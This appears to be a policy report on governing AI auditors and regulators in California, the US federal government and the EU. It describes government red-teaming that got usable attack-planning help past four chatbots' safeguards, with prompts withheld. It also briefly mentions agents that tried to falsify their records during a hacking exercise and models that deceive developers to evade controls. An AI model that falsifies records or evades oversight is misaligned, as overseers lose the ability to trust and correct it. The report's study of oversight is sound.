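An attempt to introduce neutral assignment in finance also failed. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign agencies to rate new securities of this kind. The final law replaced the plan with a study and left the next step to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which never adopted an assignment system. The agencies had argued that they would have less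 reason to do good work if they were guaranteed customers. AI auditors could become complacent for the same reason, so anyone who assigned them would need to consider their past performance.

### California's two laws

California has gone furthest in regulating AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that set conditions for calling oneself an AI auditor and created an official credential for the most expert auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry could not be left to "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

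AB 1405 makes registration compulsory for auditors who carry out "covered" audits, which examine the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. According to a legal guide published by Mondaq, an auditor must tell the state's Government Operations Agency which laws it audits against, what services it offers and what certifications it holds. It must also submit a standard operating procedure that refers to recognised technical standards. If a material detail changes, the auditor has 90 days to update the record.

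The auditor can't take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It can't evaluate its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility at the company for what is being audited.

The report has to cover:

- the scope and aims of the audit, and its limitations;
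- the results, with supporting documents;
- what the company should do about any deficiencies;
- whether the company followed its own internal safety standards.

The auditor must sign and date a statement of compliance, and keep the report and its evidence for at least ten years. After an accident, these records could help investigators learn what the auditor saw. The agency can investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting rules, and the state's accountancy board coordinates enforcement for them.

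The definition of a covered audit may exclude much of the work that evaluators now do for frontier developers. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an audit of whether a company had done so would probably count. But a study of whether a model deceives its users might not count, unless it bore on a legal duty.

SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors. An auditor that shows expertise in assessing AI risks, and in choosing which measurements and methods to use, can apply to become an independent verification organisation (IVO). Once designated, it must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its governance and any funding relevant to its independence. The first report is due no earlier than 12 months after designation.

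The legislature weakened the link between audits and legal liability before passing the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that an early draft would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models. If a certified model injured someone, the courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. According to Mondaq's guide, the meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour.

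The change was probably wise. A presumption of reasonable care would have given companies a strong reason to hire an IVO, but also to find the most lenient one. The weaker wording makes a lenient certificate less valuable, though it also gives companies less reason to seek an audit. It could even deter some, since a report of serious faults that the company then ignored would presumably also be relevant to whether it took reasonable care.

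The legislature also dropped a proposed seven-member standards commission that would have reserved two seats for businesses that develop or use AI. In the final version of the bill, the agency writes the criteria itself, in consultation with working groups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill as amended in June, lists Fathom as the bill's sponsor and trade associations for technology companies among the opponents.

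On 18 September, Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The timetable is now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2027 | The agency publishes the criteria and application process for IVOs, eight months before the deadline in SB 813. |
| 1 December 2027 | The agency sets up the register of AI auditors and starts to register them. |
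| 1 January 2029 | It becomes illegal in California to offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. |

Neither law requires any company to have an audit, and both let companies choose and pay the auditor. The ban on interests that impair objectivity could in theory apply to an auditor that earned most of its income from one client, but auditors will still hope to be hired again. California has so far regulated auditors' conduct without changing the kind of market that Duflo and colleagues found to be corrupt in Gujarat.

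### The November proposals

The executive order also called for proposals for stronger laws, including advice on placing IVOs inside the largest developers and on independently verifying the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies file. Four outside experts advised on the response, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who studies how private bodies can help regulate technology. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, focused mainly on the response's proposed emergency shutdown power, but its proposals on auditors would change the present system at least as much.

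Large developers would have to undergo audits throughout training, development and use. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set the baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies. IVOs would need a licence. They would turn the standards into tests, have sufficient access to the models and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. OpenAI's agreements with its assessors are much weaker on this point.

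The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or technical competence. The report also suggests that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies would no longer hire their own, but it proposes this less firmly than licensing. Without assignment, an IVO would depend on the state for its licence and on the company for its income, so it would have a clear reason to avoid gross misconduct but also a reason to be slightly more agreeable than its competitors.

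Another proposal would fund CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors. This would raise money from companies that can afford it. But it would tax audits, which the state wants more of, and give a company that could choose its own auditor another reason to prefer a cheap, shallow audit. A charge based on a developer's revenue or computing power would avoid these problems.

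The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and members can introduce bills from 7 December. Anthropic has welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation. Anthropic's proposed federal law, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, would require each developer to "engage" at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and publish its assessment, including any complaint about the company's conduct during the review. These are good protections, but the developer would still hire the evaluator.

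### An auditor of auditors

Registration and licensing work only if someone checks the auditors after they have qualified. In American accountancy, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this. Congress created it in 2002 in response to the Enron scandal. The board registers the firms that audit public companies, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can fine or expel them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year, and other active firms at least once every three years. Inspectors select a sample of completed audits and look for conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. A compulsory levy, mostly on public companies, pays for the board, and the SEC oversees its work.

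There is reasonable evidence that inspections help. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. It compared auditors the board could inspect with those in countries, including China, that had refused to allow inspections. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. The additional warnings may not all have been correct, but auditors under pressure from clients usually err by warning too little.

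Inspections also lose much of their value if auditors know what the inspectors will look at. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of its audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, through former PCAOB employees it had hired and a contact who still worked there. KPMG staff then reviewed those audits again. In 2019, the firm paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams. AI evaluators and their supervisors will recruit from the same small pool, so an AI version of the PCAOB would need strict rules about who learns of inspections in advance.

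American companies, not the PCAOB, choose and pay their auditors. Since 2002, a committee of independent directors has had to do the hiring, rather than the managers. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would therefore go beyond the accounting model, while California's present laws fall well short of it. Mondaq's guide describes a power to investigate alleged violations but no programme of routine inspections. An agency that waits for complaints will rarely hear of a lenient audit, because the company got the result it wanted and outsiders can't see the evidence.

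An inspector of AI audits would also have fewer agreed standards to judge them against. The PCAOB can check whether an auditor confirmed a bank balance, but there is no agreed list of steps for establishing that a model won't sabotage its developer. At first, inspections might have to concentrate on simpler faults, such as an auditor reporting tests it didn't run, failing to record that the company had refused it access, or softening its conclusions after the company commented on a draft.

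### Too few evaluators

All these remedies depend on having a reasonable number of auditors to choose from, but the specialised evaluators employ only a few hundred people between them. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which gathers money from large donors, provided METR with about $17 million to spend over several years. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, but its purpose is to promote audits rather than carry them out.

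Qualified auditors are scarcer than money for audits. Apollo's study at OpenAI occupies six staff for four months and covers one kind of misbehaviour. The six companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026. If they all wanted the same study at once, they would need 36 specialists. An earlier US government report, NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, described a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the supply, and recommended more investment in training students. That will help eventually, but it takes years to train people who can investigate a frontier developer's training runs, and AI companies can usually pay them more than a non-profit can.

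Donations let evaluators work without fees from the companies they evaluate, but they won't pay for regular audits of a whole industry. Companies can also lower the cost of an audit without paying the auditor. Under Europe's code of practice, for example, developers of the most capable models should give outside evaluators free access (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

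The shortage strengthens the main objection to accreditation, that official credentials can protect weak standards and a few established firms. This happened with credit ratings. In 1975 the SEC began to recognise certain rating agencies for regulatory purposes, without publishing clear criteria for recognition. By early 2003, after a series of mergers, only Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch were recognised. Investors and regulators relied on their ratings partly because official rules required them to, even though the agencies' methods for rating mortgage securities were poor.

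AI auditing could go the same way. Large accounting and consulting firms can handle the paperwork of registration more easily than a research group of 20 people, and AB 1405 already gives accountants a partial shortcut. SB 813 tells the agency to avoid duplicate work by letting companies reuse assessments made for similar requirements. Mondaq's guide mentions certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and SOC 2 reports on how a company protects data. Someone still has to identify what the earlier work left out. But a busy agency might accept a set of management documents as evidence of safety, although neither ISO 42001 nor SOC 2 establishes whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

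Defenders of accreditation can reply that the field is already concentrated without it. AI companies decide which evaluators gain experience with unreleased models, so newcomers have to win a company's approval before they can build a track record. A public body could open the field by publishing its criteria, granting provisional licences and giving newcomers simpler audits supervised by an experienced team. If it also assigned auditors to companies, small groups would no longer have to compete for a company's favour.

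Weak standards are harder to avoid. The June version of SB 813 would have required a review of every standard at least once a year and let independent experts propose better ones. It would also have required the state to say prominently that publishing a standard didn't mean endorsing any AI system. California could restore all three ideas when it drafts a licensing law. It could also make each licence expire after a few years and require the holder to qualify again under the latest standards, so that established auditors would have to keep up with the science to stay in business.

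## National institutions and the expertise they need

If California licenses AI auditors or assigns them to companies, its officials will have to tell a good audit from a bad one. Private auditors could do most of the testing for any government, but the government has to do some of the work itself, and for that it needs people who understand frontier models.

### What officials must be able to do themselves

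Setting audit criteria is both a political and a technical job. An auditor can measure how often a model helps with dangerous requests, but has no democratic mandate to decide whether once in a thousand attempts is acceptable. If officials set the acceptable rate without specifying how hard testers must try to get the model to help, a company can pass by putting little effort into the tests.

Officials also need to read raw evidence, because summaries can hide important details. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to test AI agents, gives an example in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Earlier tests of an agent that books flights checked only whether it booked the right flight. The agent could pass despite making a huge mistake along the way, and only someone who read the record of every step would notice.

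The state needs the computing power, model access and staff to repeat the few tests that a release depends on. Otherwise it can't settle a disagreement between a company and its auditor. It doesn't have to repeat every test. In the Gujarat experiment, technical staff re-checked only a sample of the auditors' readings.

Noticing what a company has left out is probably the hardest skill to hire for. In September 1960 a drug company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who had joined the Food and Drug Administration a month earlier, found the safety evidence thin and kept asking for more. She then came across a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients taking the drug, which the company hadn't mentioned to her. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere, but it never went on general sale in America. Kelsey could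 do this without running any trials herself because she was a physician and pharmacologist who knew what a complete application should contain, and she had the legal power to withhold approval until she got one.

The Federal Aviation Administration did much worse with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its local office had about 45 people to oversee some 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work on the agency's behalf. During development, Boeing gave the flight-control software later involved in both crashes much more power to push the nose down, and key officials at the agency didn't find out.

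Kelsey spent more than a year reviewing thalidomide. AI officials may have only days or weeks before a planned release, so they can't wait until the model arrives to start looking for specialists.

### Testing by agreement and testing by right

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models with companies' permission. Neither can order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. The European Union's AI Office is a regulator and can compel companies to cooperate. In October 2026, the Trump administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president told federal agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence", but the older name is still more familiar.

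AP puts the American institute's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. AP's ratio is more consistent with the British institute's own figure of £66 million a year.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
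| Legal basis | Government decision, no statute | Commerce Department decision, no statute | EU AI Act |
| Budget | About £66 million a year | $10 million a year | Reportedly €46.5 million at the start, for all its work |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Under a third of the British total | More than 125, including lawyers and economists |
| Pay | Up to £145,000 in 2025 job advertisements, over half of it a technical allowance | Federal scales, which stop just below $200,000 for most scientists | The EU's ordinary scales for contract staff |
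| Access to models | Agreements with companies | Agreements with companies | Legal power to demand it |

Voluntary agreements have given national institutes surprisingly good access, more than most private evaluators have had. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the British institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with no safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to the models that monitor for misuse. Anthropic gave both institutes access to its Claude models at several stages of development.

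In the United States, the testing agreements began with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Rozen and Godoy, in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*, reported that the Trump administration had extended them to Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft. The Commerce Department removed its description of the new agreements from its website in May 2026 without explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements didn't require anyone to publish results.

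The British institute has a stronger public record than CAISI on recent models. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered and none from CAISI. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, although some newer models took its experts far longer.

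In late 2024 the two institutes published the results of joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks as agents built on leading American models. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI has continued to test models, but outsiders can no longer judge how well it does so.

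Since August 2026, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents and model access and to fine companies that break the AI Act. A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises it. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across the EU, it can send the office a "qualified alert", which can lead to an investigation. Panel members must be independent of AI developers, which protects their judgement but excludes most people with current experience of training a frontier model.

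Panel members have other jobs, so the office still needs a standing team. It has tried to fill part of the gap with contractors, and in 2025 the Commission advertised about €9 million of work on evaluating the most serious risks. The office has issued guidance and organised the drafting of the code of practice. Although it has the strongest powers of any such body, it has published the least testing, and it doesn't appear to have published a detailed test of any recent frontier model.

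### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It created a way for the federal government to examine models with advanced hacking ability before most customers can use them. According to the text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process works as follows:

1. Federal agencies build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models".
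2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as power and banking systems.

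The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It required other agencies to strengthen federal networks and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain better security tools, including the covered models where appropriate.

Companies don't have to do any of this. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It counts the 30 days from the release to trusted partners, which could come weeks before public release, although some coverage, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, described them as a period before public release. "Up to 30 days" also sets no minimum, so a developer that allowed two days would still be taking part.

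Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the order builds significant institutions even though it is voluntary in form. CAISI was already testing unreleased models, so the law firm isn't quite right to call the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before deployment. But the order did bring in the NSA and define a stage at which a review should happen.

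The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, identified several gaps. The order didn't define a covered frontier model or provide new funding. Developers could decline to take part, and the review might be too short to find dangers. Collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would also create a new target for spies and criminals.

The tests are also limited by their subject matter. Because the threshold depends on hacking ability, the process could miss a model that gives excellent advice on biological weapons but is mediocre at breaking into computers. The process also doesn't address whether a model deceives its developer. CAISI's wider remit could make up for these gaps, but under the order, the NSA decides what is covered.

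Another criticism, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models before the agencies take the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and security specialists, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. But they depend on the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to, so they would be better placed to correct a technical error than to resist political pressure. The federation also wants published criteria for trusted partners, since early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable.

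### Secret rules

The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August but had no plans to publish it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft reviewed a draft at the White House on 4 August. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

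The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to pass, and a hostile government could learn which weaknesses American agencies worry about most. There is much less reason to keep the review procedure secret. The government could publish which kinds of model it reviews, how long reviews take, who decides and what happens after a bad result, without revealing any of the questions. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a released model passed the review,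 failed it or was never reviewed.

### Expertise without influence

Some of the most important American decisions about models in 2026 bypassed the new process. In June the government used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on their security before letting them return. CAISI seems to have tested the model days beforehand, and its head was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities. But Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence and that the outcome depended on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

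The government therefore had both the power to act and people who understood the model, but no rule connecting the two. Without such a rule, a company can't know what evidence would get its product back on sale. It may also join a voluntary review mainly because it fears what will happen if it doesn't. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' willingness to comply.

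CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked as a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of the parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was also serving as CAISI's acting director.

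In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decision-makers. Two former officials told AP that staff had been asked to report to the White House informally.

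Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that displease the industry. Supporters think the move could give CAISI more attention and money. Both could be right, since the evaluators might gain influence with the president but lose the freedom to contradict him in public. British experience suggests that working close to political leaders isn't necessarily harmful. The UK institute has been part of the prime minister's department since July 2026, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute has also published findings, so people would easily notice if it stopped.

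CAISI has no such protection. Congress could give it some by putting it into law, with a fixed term for the director and a duty to publish results after removing dangerous details. H.R. 9363, which the House science committee approved unanimously, would establish the institute by statute with $20 million a year. The president's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from 4 October, until the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

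### The GAO's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal programmes for Congress and doesn't report to the president. In spring 2026 its investigators tested four AI platforms without telling the companies. The report, dated 16 October, became public on 18 November. MeriTalk (2026) describes the test's design and results.

The GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used American platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two to a scenario involving an explosive attack meant to cause mass casualties, and two to a scenario involving an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The investigators tried to get information that would help plan each attack, then assembled plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. They checked what they safely could through research,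 surveillance and consultation with experts.

Safeguards worked some of the time on all four platforms, which refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. But the investigators got usable information from every platform in less than 12 hours of testing. The GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, but noted that a real attack would also depend on circumstances beyond the information supplied. It withheld the prompts and methods, and didn't identify in its detailed findings which platform gave which answer.

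Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, replied by describing their work to strengthen safeguards. Anthropic said the tests captured a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't support comparisons between platforms. The GAO agreed. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused many requests or offered safer answers, and it asked where the details in the plans had come from. The GAO referred to additional information in its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information an attacker could use.

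OpenAI's question matters because the investigators combined the platforms' answers with other material, so the tests can't show how much the AI contributed. A second team doing the same task with only a search engine would have been a useful comparison. The investigators may also have been more skilled than a typical attacker, or less persistent. Two platforms per scenario are too few to give a reliable failure rate for either kind of request.

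The tests show that these safeguards did not reliably stop a determined user in spring 2026. One success on each of the four platforms is enough to establish that. The GAO ran the tests without special access to the models or any company's permission, and published the result while CAISI was publishing nothing. It could not have run a similar covert test on an unreleased model, or on one that a company uses only internally.

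Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the work and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, said one of its first hearings in the new Congress would examine AI risks. The GAO can't order companies to fix anything, so the effect of its tests will depend on what Congress does with the results.

### Hiring and keeping specialists

Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in July that government struggles to recruit people who could easily earn more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI's budget has been $10 million for three years in a row. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. At the rates Brundage and colleagues estimate, the same $10 million would pay for about ten moderate-assurance audits and leave nothing for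 staff to read them.

Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored H.R. 9363, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He proposed that sum in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI would need. That would still be small compared with what developers spend, but a public evaluator doesn't have to build its own models.

More money helps an institute only if pay rules let it spend the money on salaries. Britain's technical allowance is a practical way to pay a scarce specialist more than twice the basic civil service rate without raising everyone else's pay, but the institute still can't match company salaries. Institutes compete partly by offering work that researchers can't do elsewhere, with access to several developers' unreleased models and influence over public policy.

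Kratsios wants experts to come to CAISI for "tours of duty". This would bring in people who know how companies currently train and test models, which is useful because such knowledge quickly goes out of date. But these evaluators may be judging a former employer or hoping to impress a future one. Burns's removal shows another difficulty, which is that an administration may treat experience at a particular company as a sign of political loyalty.

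People who design public policy also change jobs. Of the 18 writers and advisers listed in *Trust but Verify*, the study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one was at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at California's Office of Emergency Services by the time it appeared. These moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased, and governments would lose a lot if they refused to consult people who might later join a company.

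American law already bars federal officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, so an evaluator who arrived with OpenAI shares would have to sell them or not work on OpenAI's models. Senior officials who leave can't lobby their old agency for a year, but they can usually take a job at a company it tested. An institute could also bar staff from leading evaluations of a recent employer, and require them to withdraw from a company's case as soon as they start discussing a job there. The institute would lose less expertise under these rules than under a long ban on moving between it and the companies it tests.

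### State capacity, licensed regulators or a burden on developers

One view is that the state should hold most of the expertise. Public evaluators don't need to please a client, and they can use secret intelligence about what terrorists and hostile governments are trying to do. Some tests can hardly be done any other way. Judging whether a model has revealed classified information about nuclear weapons requires people who are allowed to know it, which is partly why Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The main objection is that state expertise is fragile. In 2026, CAISI had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI. The administration still silenced and sidelined it within a few months.

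Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a different approach in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company covered by the law would have to choose and pay one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules and check compliance. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government would monitor the results and withdraw licences from regulators that fell short. California's November proposals for licensed verification organisations borrow part of this idea, although the state would keep more control over the standards.

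Hadfield and Clark argue that private firms can hire faster, pay more and update their methods sooner than a ministry. Competition might also produce better tests. But if companies choose their regulator, they may choose a lenient one, as drivers in New York did with garages. Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to prevent this, so the scheme needs officials who can spot a lenient regulator.

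Measuring outcomes would work quite well for frequent harms, such as fraud committed with an AI system, because the government could count cases and compare regulators, but it would work badly for catastrophes. Suppose the target is a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and a careless regulator allows a 10% chance. There would still be a 59% chance of five years without a disaster, and the careless regulator's record would then look the same as a good one's. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes much the same expertise it had hoped to leave to them.

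Another approach is to require developers to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it. They know the model best and can afford the work, so officials could concentrate on finding flaws in the argument. The state would do less testing and need fewer officials, but those officials would have to be very good. A developer with a hundred safety researchers can write a case too long and polished for five officials to pick apart in a month. If the officials have to reject whatever they can't verify, they will hold up safe models, and each delay will increase the pressure on them to approve cases they haven't fully understood.

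## Powers to inspect, fine, correct and shut down

An official who finds a flaw in a developer's safety case needs legal authority to act on it. The mildest useful power is to demand documents, and the strongest is to order a company to shut a model down. In between, governments can protect whistleblowers, test models themselves, require audits, order corrections, impose fines and take a model off the market. The strong powers depend on the mild ones, because officials can't justify a shutdown without evidence from documents, insiders or tests.

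The European Commission already has most of these powers over general-purpose AI models. California has fewer, though its government proposed several more in November 2026.

| Power | European Commission | California, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes, with fines for false or missing answers | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks; subpoenas in an investigation |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, including contractors and former staff | Yes, but only staff who work on serious risks |
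| Test a model | Yes, with access to source code | No |
| Require an outside audit | No yearly audit, though its code of practice calls for outside evaluators | No |
| Order corrections | Yes | Only through a court |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Withdraw a model | Yes, from the EU market | Only through a court |
| Order an emergency shutdown | No special procedure | Proposed |

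### What companies and their staff must report

California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at companies that build frontier models. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the bill became law. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's disclosure rules. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update.

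SB 53 protects these employees when they go to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate, but it does not list outside evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR. Even if he is right, this part of the law would not obviously have protected him.

Legislators removed contractors from the protection late in the process. Johnson reported that the November proposals would cover contractors again and add former employees. The EU's general whistleblower rules, which now apply to breaches of the AI Act, already cover both groups, but they may not help an engineer employed in San Francisco much in practice.

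SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: someone steals or tampers with model weights and a person dies or is injured, a developer loses control of a model with the same result, or a catastrophic risk materialises. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

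The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it probably falls outside the first three categories. Some of the agents tried to falsify their records, which might bring it under the fourth. But they did so during a hacking exercise, and lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had designed the exercise to elicit deception. A reporting rule should make clear whether a company must report an incident this serious.

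Deadlines for reporting incidents vary widely. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, and up to 15 for other incidents. In California, the clock starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly can report later without missing the deadline.

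The public may learn very little even from prompt reports. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services publishes only an annual summary of anonymous, aggregated information. The first is due on 1 January 2027.

### The EU's route from a question to a recall

A full case under the AI Act powers that took effect on 2 August 2026 would have five steps, but the Commission can stop at any of them.

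1. The AI Office learns of a possible problem, for example through a qualified alert from its scientific panel. Article 90 requires the alert to give reasons and describe the facts. Companies that build products on a model can also complain about its developer.
2. The Commission demands documents. Under the rules in the European Commission's *Article 91*, it must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The panel can ask the Commission to obtain information for its own work.
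3. The AI Office tests the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this if the documents were insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, which means a danger that could affect the EU as a whole. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can use outside experts and demand access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including source code.
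4. The Commission tells the developer what to change. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can require the developer to meet its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. The Commission imposes a fine. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently.

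The Act says that the Commission may "request" measures, but a developer can face a fine for refusing them, ignoring a request for documents or denying access to the model. European officials can therefore insist on the access that METR and Apollo have to negotiate for.

Suppose a bank complains to the AI Office after finding that the model behind its customer service agent has been copying passwords. The Office could ask the developer for its test results and incident records. If these didn't explain the behaviour, it could appoint experts to test the model and read the relevant code. If the experts found that the model would probably do the same for thousands of other customers, the Commission could require a fix, or take the model off the European market until the developer had one.

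The developer could also try to settle. Before demanding access or changes, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. This could be much faster than a contested decision, and the company could no longer change its promise on its own. But an office short of specialists might accept too little because it can't tell whether the offer is adequate.

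Before the Commission can order measures against a systemic risk, one of its strongest powers, it must test the model and find "serious and substantiated concern". This protects developers from orders based on rumour, but the process could take weeks, and the articles set out no faster procedure for emergencies.

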